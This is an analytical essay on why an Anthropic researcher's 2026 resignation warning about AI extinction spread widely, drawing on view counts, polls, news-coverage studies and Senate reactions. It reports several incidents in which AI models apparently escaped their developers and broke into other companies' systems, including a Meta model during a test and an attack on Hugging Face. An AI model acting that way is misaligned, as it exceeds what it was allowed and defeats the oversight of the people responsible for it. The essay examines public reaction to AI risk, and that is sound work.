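| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by 2030, and the companies are racing ahead anyway | About 150 million in under 48 hours | Several companies had admitted break-ins by their models |

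Seniority doesn't explain the difference. Hinton is a Nobel laureate, Leike had led a safety team at OpenAI, and Sharma had led one at Anthropic, whereas Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months.

Leike complained about a company's priorities, while Coxon told readers that they might die within a few years, though Lichtenberg calls the two posts "nearly identical". Sharma was vaguer still, and in the passage quoted by The American Bazaar he traced the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Coxon's plain wording probably helped the post spread. Hinton's warning was also plain, but its audience can't be compared with Coxon's because it reached most people through newspapers and television.

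### What a "view" counts

X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user doesn't open or read it. The same person can add more than one view, for example by scrolling past the post on a phone and later on a laptop.

Fortune (2026) wrote that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg refers to "over 100 million accounts". Both mistake views for people. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), X had about 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January, so 100 million people would be four-fifths of them. If viewers saw the post three times on average, 150 million views would mean 50 million people. The true average isn't public.

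Coxon's post had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's in a similar period. Repeat views can't account for a gap this large, because they inflate the counts for Leike and Sharma as well.

### Did the break-ins prepare the audience?

Forlini suggests that the summer's break-ins, which a victim, the developers and the press revealed, gave the public a concrete example of AI going out of control. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* makes a similar point and notes that Coxon mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon hoped the attack would make the companies more willing to slow down together.

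The dates fit this explanation, since Leike and Sharma spoke before the break-ins. The July letter counts against it, because the letter came after OpenAI's models had escaped and its signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, yet it got much less attention than Coxon. Either the break-ins were not enough by themselves to draw wide attention, or a request for government support was too mild to spread. Meta's incident also became public only in August, so by September people had heard of more cases.

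### Did anger about data centres?

Lichtenberg's main explanation is the change in public opinion on data centres. Pollsters found an even three-way split at the start of 2026 and majority opposition by February or March. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by the *Economist* and YouGov, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes protests across the United States in July.

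People who distrust AI companies over their electricity bills may be more willing to believe other bad things about them. But Sharma's resignation drew only about a million views, even though it came in the month when opinion was turning, so this effect would have had to grow a great deal by September. The polls also cover only American adults, while people anywhere can read X. It would be better to test whether Coxon's posts spread faster in places with a data-centre dispute than in similar places without one.

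### Did confirmation from inside Anthropic?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Axios wrote in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive".

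Reporters usually have to set a former employee's accusation against a company's denial. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, however, a current manager there agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026) covered the resignation the next morning in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI drew a much weaker confirmation from Altman, who agreed that the company had more to do but didn't mention extinction.

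The timing is also consistent with Hubinger's confirmation helping the post spread. Coxon posted on a Tuesday evening in California, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had reported Hubinger's reply by 07:33 Greenwich time the next morning. Most of the views therefore came after the confirmation. But Hubinger may have replied because the post was already spreading. Hourly view counts would help settle this.

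### Did the shares he gave up?

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* the day after his post. This made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company before its stock-market listing. But he still holds equity in OpenAI. His warning could lower the value of those shares if it led to stricter rules, or raise it if it mainly hurt Anthropic.

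The sacrifice can't explain the initial surge, because the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the interview. The sacrifice may have kept the story going and made later interviewers more sympathetic.

### Was it luck?

Some of the difference may be chance. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", which relies on people judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. When someone states a fear in public, others find it more plausible because they have just heard it, and they repeat it to more people. A belief can spread this way whether it is true or false.

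A related model, the information cascade, shows that a crowd's agreement may be weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a claim. Each person can see the earlier decisions and also has private evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. If the earlier decisions and the private evidence balance out, the person follows their own evidence.

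If the first two people endorse the claim, the third should endorse it too, even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her faces the same choice and does the same, so later endorsements add no evidence to the first two. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. Both people in a pair are right four times in nine and wrong once in nine, so one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer.

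This model explains why reach is no evidence of truth, although users of X don't follow it exactly and many who saw Coxon's post didn't endorse it. Coxon's warning had 150 times the reach of Sharma's, but that doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

Chance is hard to test as an explanation because it fits almost any outcome. Reporters could ask which large accounts shared the post first and how X's ranking system treated it. X holds most of that data. Its owner, Elon Musk, also runs a competitor of both companies that Coxon accused, so these questions would be fair even if the answers revealed nothing unusual.

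Someone may also have planned part of the spread. Coxon gave many interviews at once, and *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, on the marketing trade site ContentGrip, notes that the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive on the same day as his post. AI safety groups had been recruiting online video makers since at least April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But many publicity campaigns fail. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta likewise writes of covert propaganda that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

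### Why one case can't settle it

By September, the break-ins were public and most Americans opposed data centres in their area. Coxon's colleagues also confirmed his account within hours. None of the earlier resignations had all three of these conditions, so comparing the cases can't show which condition mattered most or whether a combination was needed. Five warnings are far too few to distinguish between this many explanations, particularly when two of the warnings have no view count.

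The confirmation seems to me the best supported of the specific causes, because it was new and came early. The forgone shares are the least supported, because the public learned of them late. Researchers would learn more from a second resignation with similar wording but no support from colleagues than from further study of Coxon's.

Later attention is even harder to attribute to the Anthropic researcher who resigned. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in the following days and drew more attention to AI risk.

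### The complaint that Coxon showed no evidence

Some journalists thought the story deserved less attention than it got. The technology reporter Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and asked for proof of specific negligence that someone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck pointed out that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public, and so was not a whistleblower. Forlini, who quotes both, adds that Coxon didn't name a project to stop, a leader to remove or a law to pass. She thinks a vague warning is more likely to make people anxious than to change anything.

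These criticisms are partly based on the assumption that Coxon withheld evidence of wrongdoing. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would do so later, under pressure to race, which no leaked email could prove. His other main claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, is about opinion inside the companies. Hubinger's reply supports it, though an anonymous staff survey would have been stronger evidence.

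Forlini also argues that a general warning without documents may make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they won't feel that they have to prove everything themselves. Stating an opinion is also legally safer than handing over an internal report.

It is uncertain whether Coxon encouraged others. Three of his colleagues spoke up almost immediately, but all three already worked on safety, and many employees had signed the July letter before he resigned.

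### What documented stories achieved

Documented stories have often led to quicker and more definite changes. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause less than a week after Vox reported on its exit agreements. Meta deleted passages from its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them. The Meta story also drew public backlash and congressional scrutiny, as the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* recounts.

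In both cases the document contained a sentence that the company could remove. Readers could understand the harm without technical knowledge, and the company couldn't plausibly deny its own text. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to Coxon, because a company can quickly delete a clause but can't eliminate a risk that its researchers don't know how to reduce.

Many documented investigations get little notice, according to Jiménez Arandia, a Spanish reporter who has spent years investigating public-sector algorithms. When he worked on *El Confidencial*'s investigation of the Catalan prison algorithm, he thought focusing on a real person would make it more compelling to general readers. Through an association of prisoners' relatives, he found Jesús, a prisoner whom the system had assessed, and showed how Jesús's age, crime and history of drug use affected the result.

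Reporters can tell the story of a biased algorithm or a polluting power plant through someone it harmed, but extinction from AI has no victims yet. The closest substitutes are people affected by smaller failures, such as the staff who had to clean up after the attack on Hugging Face. They can make the subject vivid, but a story about them shouldn't imply that the attack proves the risk of extinction.

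### What stands in the way

News is mostly about things that have happened, and extinction is a future harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts reports about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. It classified Coxon's resignation as a hazard (OECD, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, 2026). Editors who make the same distinction will usually choose an incident over a hazard for the front page.

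Researchers' language is another obstacle. They discuss "p(doom)", the probability of doom, and may use a figure such as 10% to express great uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Most people have never had to interpret such a number. Axios explained Hubinger's figure by asking readers to imagine an aircraft maker's head of safety saying that the next generation of planes had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison conveys how unusual the admission is, but engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of flights, whereas Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement.

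Readers may also suspect marketing, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Many people took Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or an attempt to use fear to promote Anthropic before its listing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports a related charge, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and encourage rules that would suit the largest companies. Axios responds that its reporters had talked to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that the fear is justified or that executives never find it useful.

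Other news can also change how people understand a warning. According to Lichtenberg, much of the public saw Leike's departure from OpenAI as one more episode in the struggle over Altman's job. Coxon's resignation did not share attention with another story, at least for a day, and PBS News Hour opened its 9 September programme with it.

The latest of the five warnings in the table spread furthest on X, so any fatigue from repeated warnings evidently did not prevent a large response. Forlini alluded to the repetition by opening her article with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". Fatigue may affect what people do more than what they read. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an imagined reader who sees the news about extinction and then asks a chatbot to draft an email.

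### Which risks get into the news

The more often and prominently news outlets cover an issue, the more important their audience tends to consider it. Researchers call this effect agenda-setting, and Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it in a 1972 study of voters. It concerns which issues people consider important more than what they conclude about them. Someone who reads ten articles about human extinction from AI may still think the idea is nonsense, but is more likely to mention it when a pollster asks about the dangers of AI. Editors also choose stories that their readers already care about, so a match between coverage and public concern doesn't show which came first.

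Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used 41 search terms to find articles about AI, excluded outlets without a rating for political leaning, and downloaded the articles that were not behind a paywall. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then identified articles about AI's effects and summarised the harmful effects they described. The final sample contained 16,312 articles from 27 countries. An article can count in more than one row of this table.

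| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from outlets rated right-biased and 6.8% of articles from outlets rated left-biased. Environmental risk appeared in 0.7% and 2.4%, respectively. Existential risk got the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and the least in Africa.

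These percentages are approximate. GPT-4o's sorting agreed only moderately with the human coders', scoring 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the right cases, but in some of these, only about 60% of the cases it found belonged there. It is safer to conclude that existential risk was a small part of the coverage than to rely on the exact figure of one article in 14.

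In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries, the same researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos) instead sorted their material into seven categories from a repository of AI risks compiled at MIT. GPT-4o did much better here, scoring 0.90 on a hand-labelled sample of 300 harms. Among 12,385 articles, the share mentioning socioeconomic or environmental harm ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa, and was 37.3% in the United States. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 31.1% of American articles, the lowest share of the six countries, and in 38.6% of Australian ones.

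In this study, extinction falls under the broader category of failures and limitations of AI systems, which 20.0% of the American articles mentioned. Within it, right-biased American outlets wrote about AI that might annihilate humanity, while left-biased ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards.

Right-biased and left-biased American outlets also covered different problems within the same risk category, discrimination and toxic content. The category appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9% of those from left-biased ones. The right-biased outlets complained of AI that was unfair to conservatives or drew America's founders as people of colour, while the left-biased ones covered mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour.

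Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-biased outlets, so the figures for those outlets are less certain than the rest. The two studies use the same news database and cover the same period, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Both count articles rather than readers, and both end almost two years before Coxon's resignation.

### Does extinction get too much attention?

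Some critics think stories about future AI catastrophe get too much attention, even when their share is small. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A *Washington Post* article that year called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. In these critics' view, frightening stories about the future help AI companies by drawing attention away from harms the companies could be held accountable for now.

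*Big bang, low bar* replies to these two articles with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason not to dismiss extinction just because it is unproven. But an editor can't use the principle to decide how much space to give extinction, since it could justify attention to almost any disaster that someone described as large enough.

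In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim that extinction stories distract the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read none. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

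The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount, which could have been chance, in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen.

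One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a small difference in the opposite direction. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident, because Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction but did not prove that it never happens.

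Participants read a few headlines once and answered questions immediately, so the experiments can't show what months of coverage would do. They also don't cover editors, donors and legislators, whose time and money really are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws the same distinction. A newsroom with one AI reporter can't send her to a safety conference and a welfare office on the same day, even if its readers care about both.

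### What the polls can show

Many Americans worried about extinction from AI well before Coxon resigned. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). SmarterArticles reports that in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The public's readiness to agree therefore can't explain why Coxon's warning spread and earlier ones didn't.

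Polls taken after his resignation also found widespread concern:

- Nearly three in four Americans thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, and more than half thought slowing AI development would be good, in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).
- Most wanted to slow development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.
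- Almost three in four feared that AI could threaten human survival, in a poll covered by International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).
- In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as reported by Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

The difference between the 53% from 2025 and the "almost three in four" from 2026 may be due to the wording of the questions rather than to Coxon. Pollsters asked in 2025 whether AI was likely to destroy humanity and in 2026 whether it could threaten human survival, and more people will agree that something could happen than that it probably will. To measure his effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after 8 September. Even then, the executives' calls for a slowdown could account for part of any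 change.

### From a story to the Senate

Politicians reacted to Coxon within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Sanders and others had already introduced legislation to ban superintelligent AI, according to a BetaKit article published just after the resignation. The resignation story gave his proposal a larger audience. Cruz's remark is better evidence of a change in who was willing to talk about extinction, but it didn't commit him to vote for anything.

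Stories about data centres had already affected politics without any mention of extinction. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction over the summer. In August, Senate Republicans' campaign organisation privately warned AI companies that anger about data centres threatened a seat in Ohio, according to Mint Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026). Voters can see a data centre and read their electricity bill, and they know which official approved the site.

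Allaham and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, name three conditions for an issue to become politicised: competing political positions, heavy coverage and a public that thinks the issue matters. After Coxon's resignation, coverage was clearly heavy and the public clearly thought the issue mattered. Competing political positions began to appear within a week, when President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). If Americans start to judge the risk according to their party, further coverage could harden opinions instead of changing them.

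A month before Coxon resigned, a more specific story had reached the Senate through press reports. On 5 August 2026 Reuters relayed The Information's report that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a test. Two days later Blunt Rochester (2026), a Democratic senator from Delaware, sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter whose footnotes cite Reuters, *The Guardian* and the BBC. She asked for a timeline with exact times, complete transcripts of the test runs, the name of any federal agency that Meta had told, and details of any earlier incidents. She requested answers by 7 September.

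The letter thanks Meta for sharing its findings publicly and doesn't mention that The Information reported the story first. A reader who saw only the letter would credit the company for a disclosure that followed a reporter's work. The mistake matters if legislators use the case to judge how well voluntary disclosure works.

Meta could have ignored a letter from one senator, which has no legal force, but the news reports had given her a named model, a test contractor and a fault to ask about. Coxon's posts were far more famous, yet they gave Cruz and Sanders nothing comparable to ask Anthropic about.
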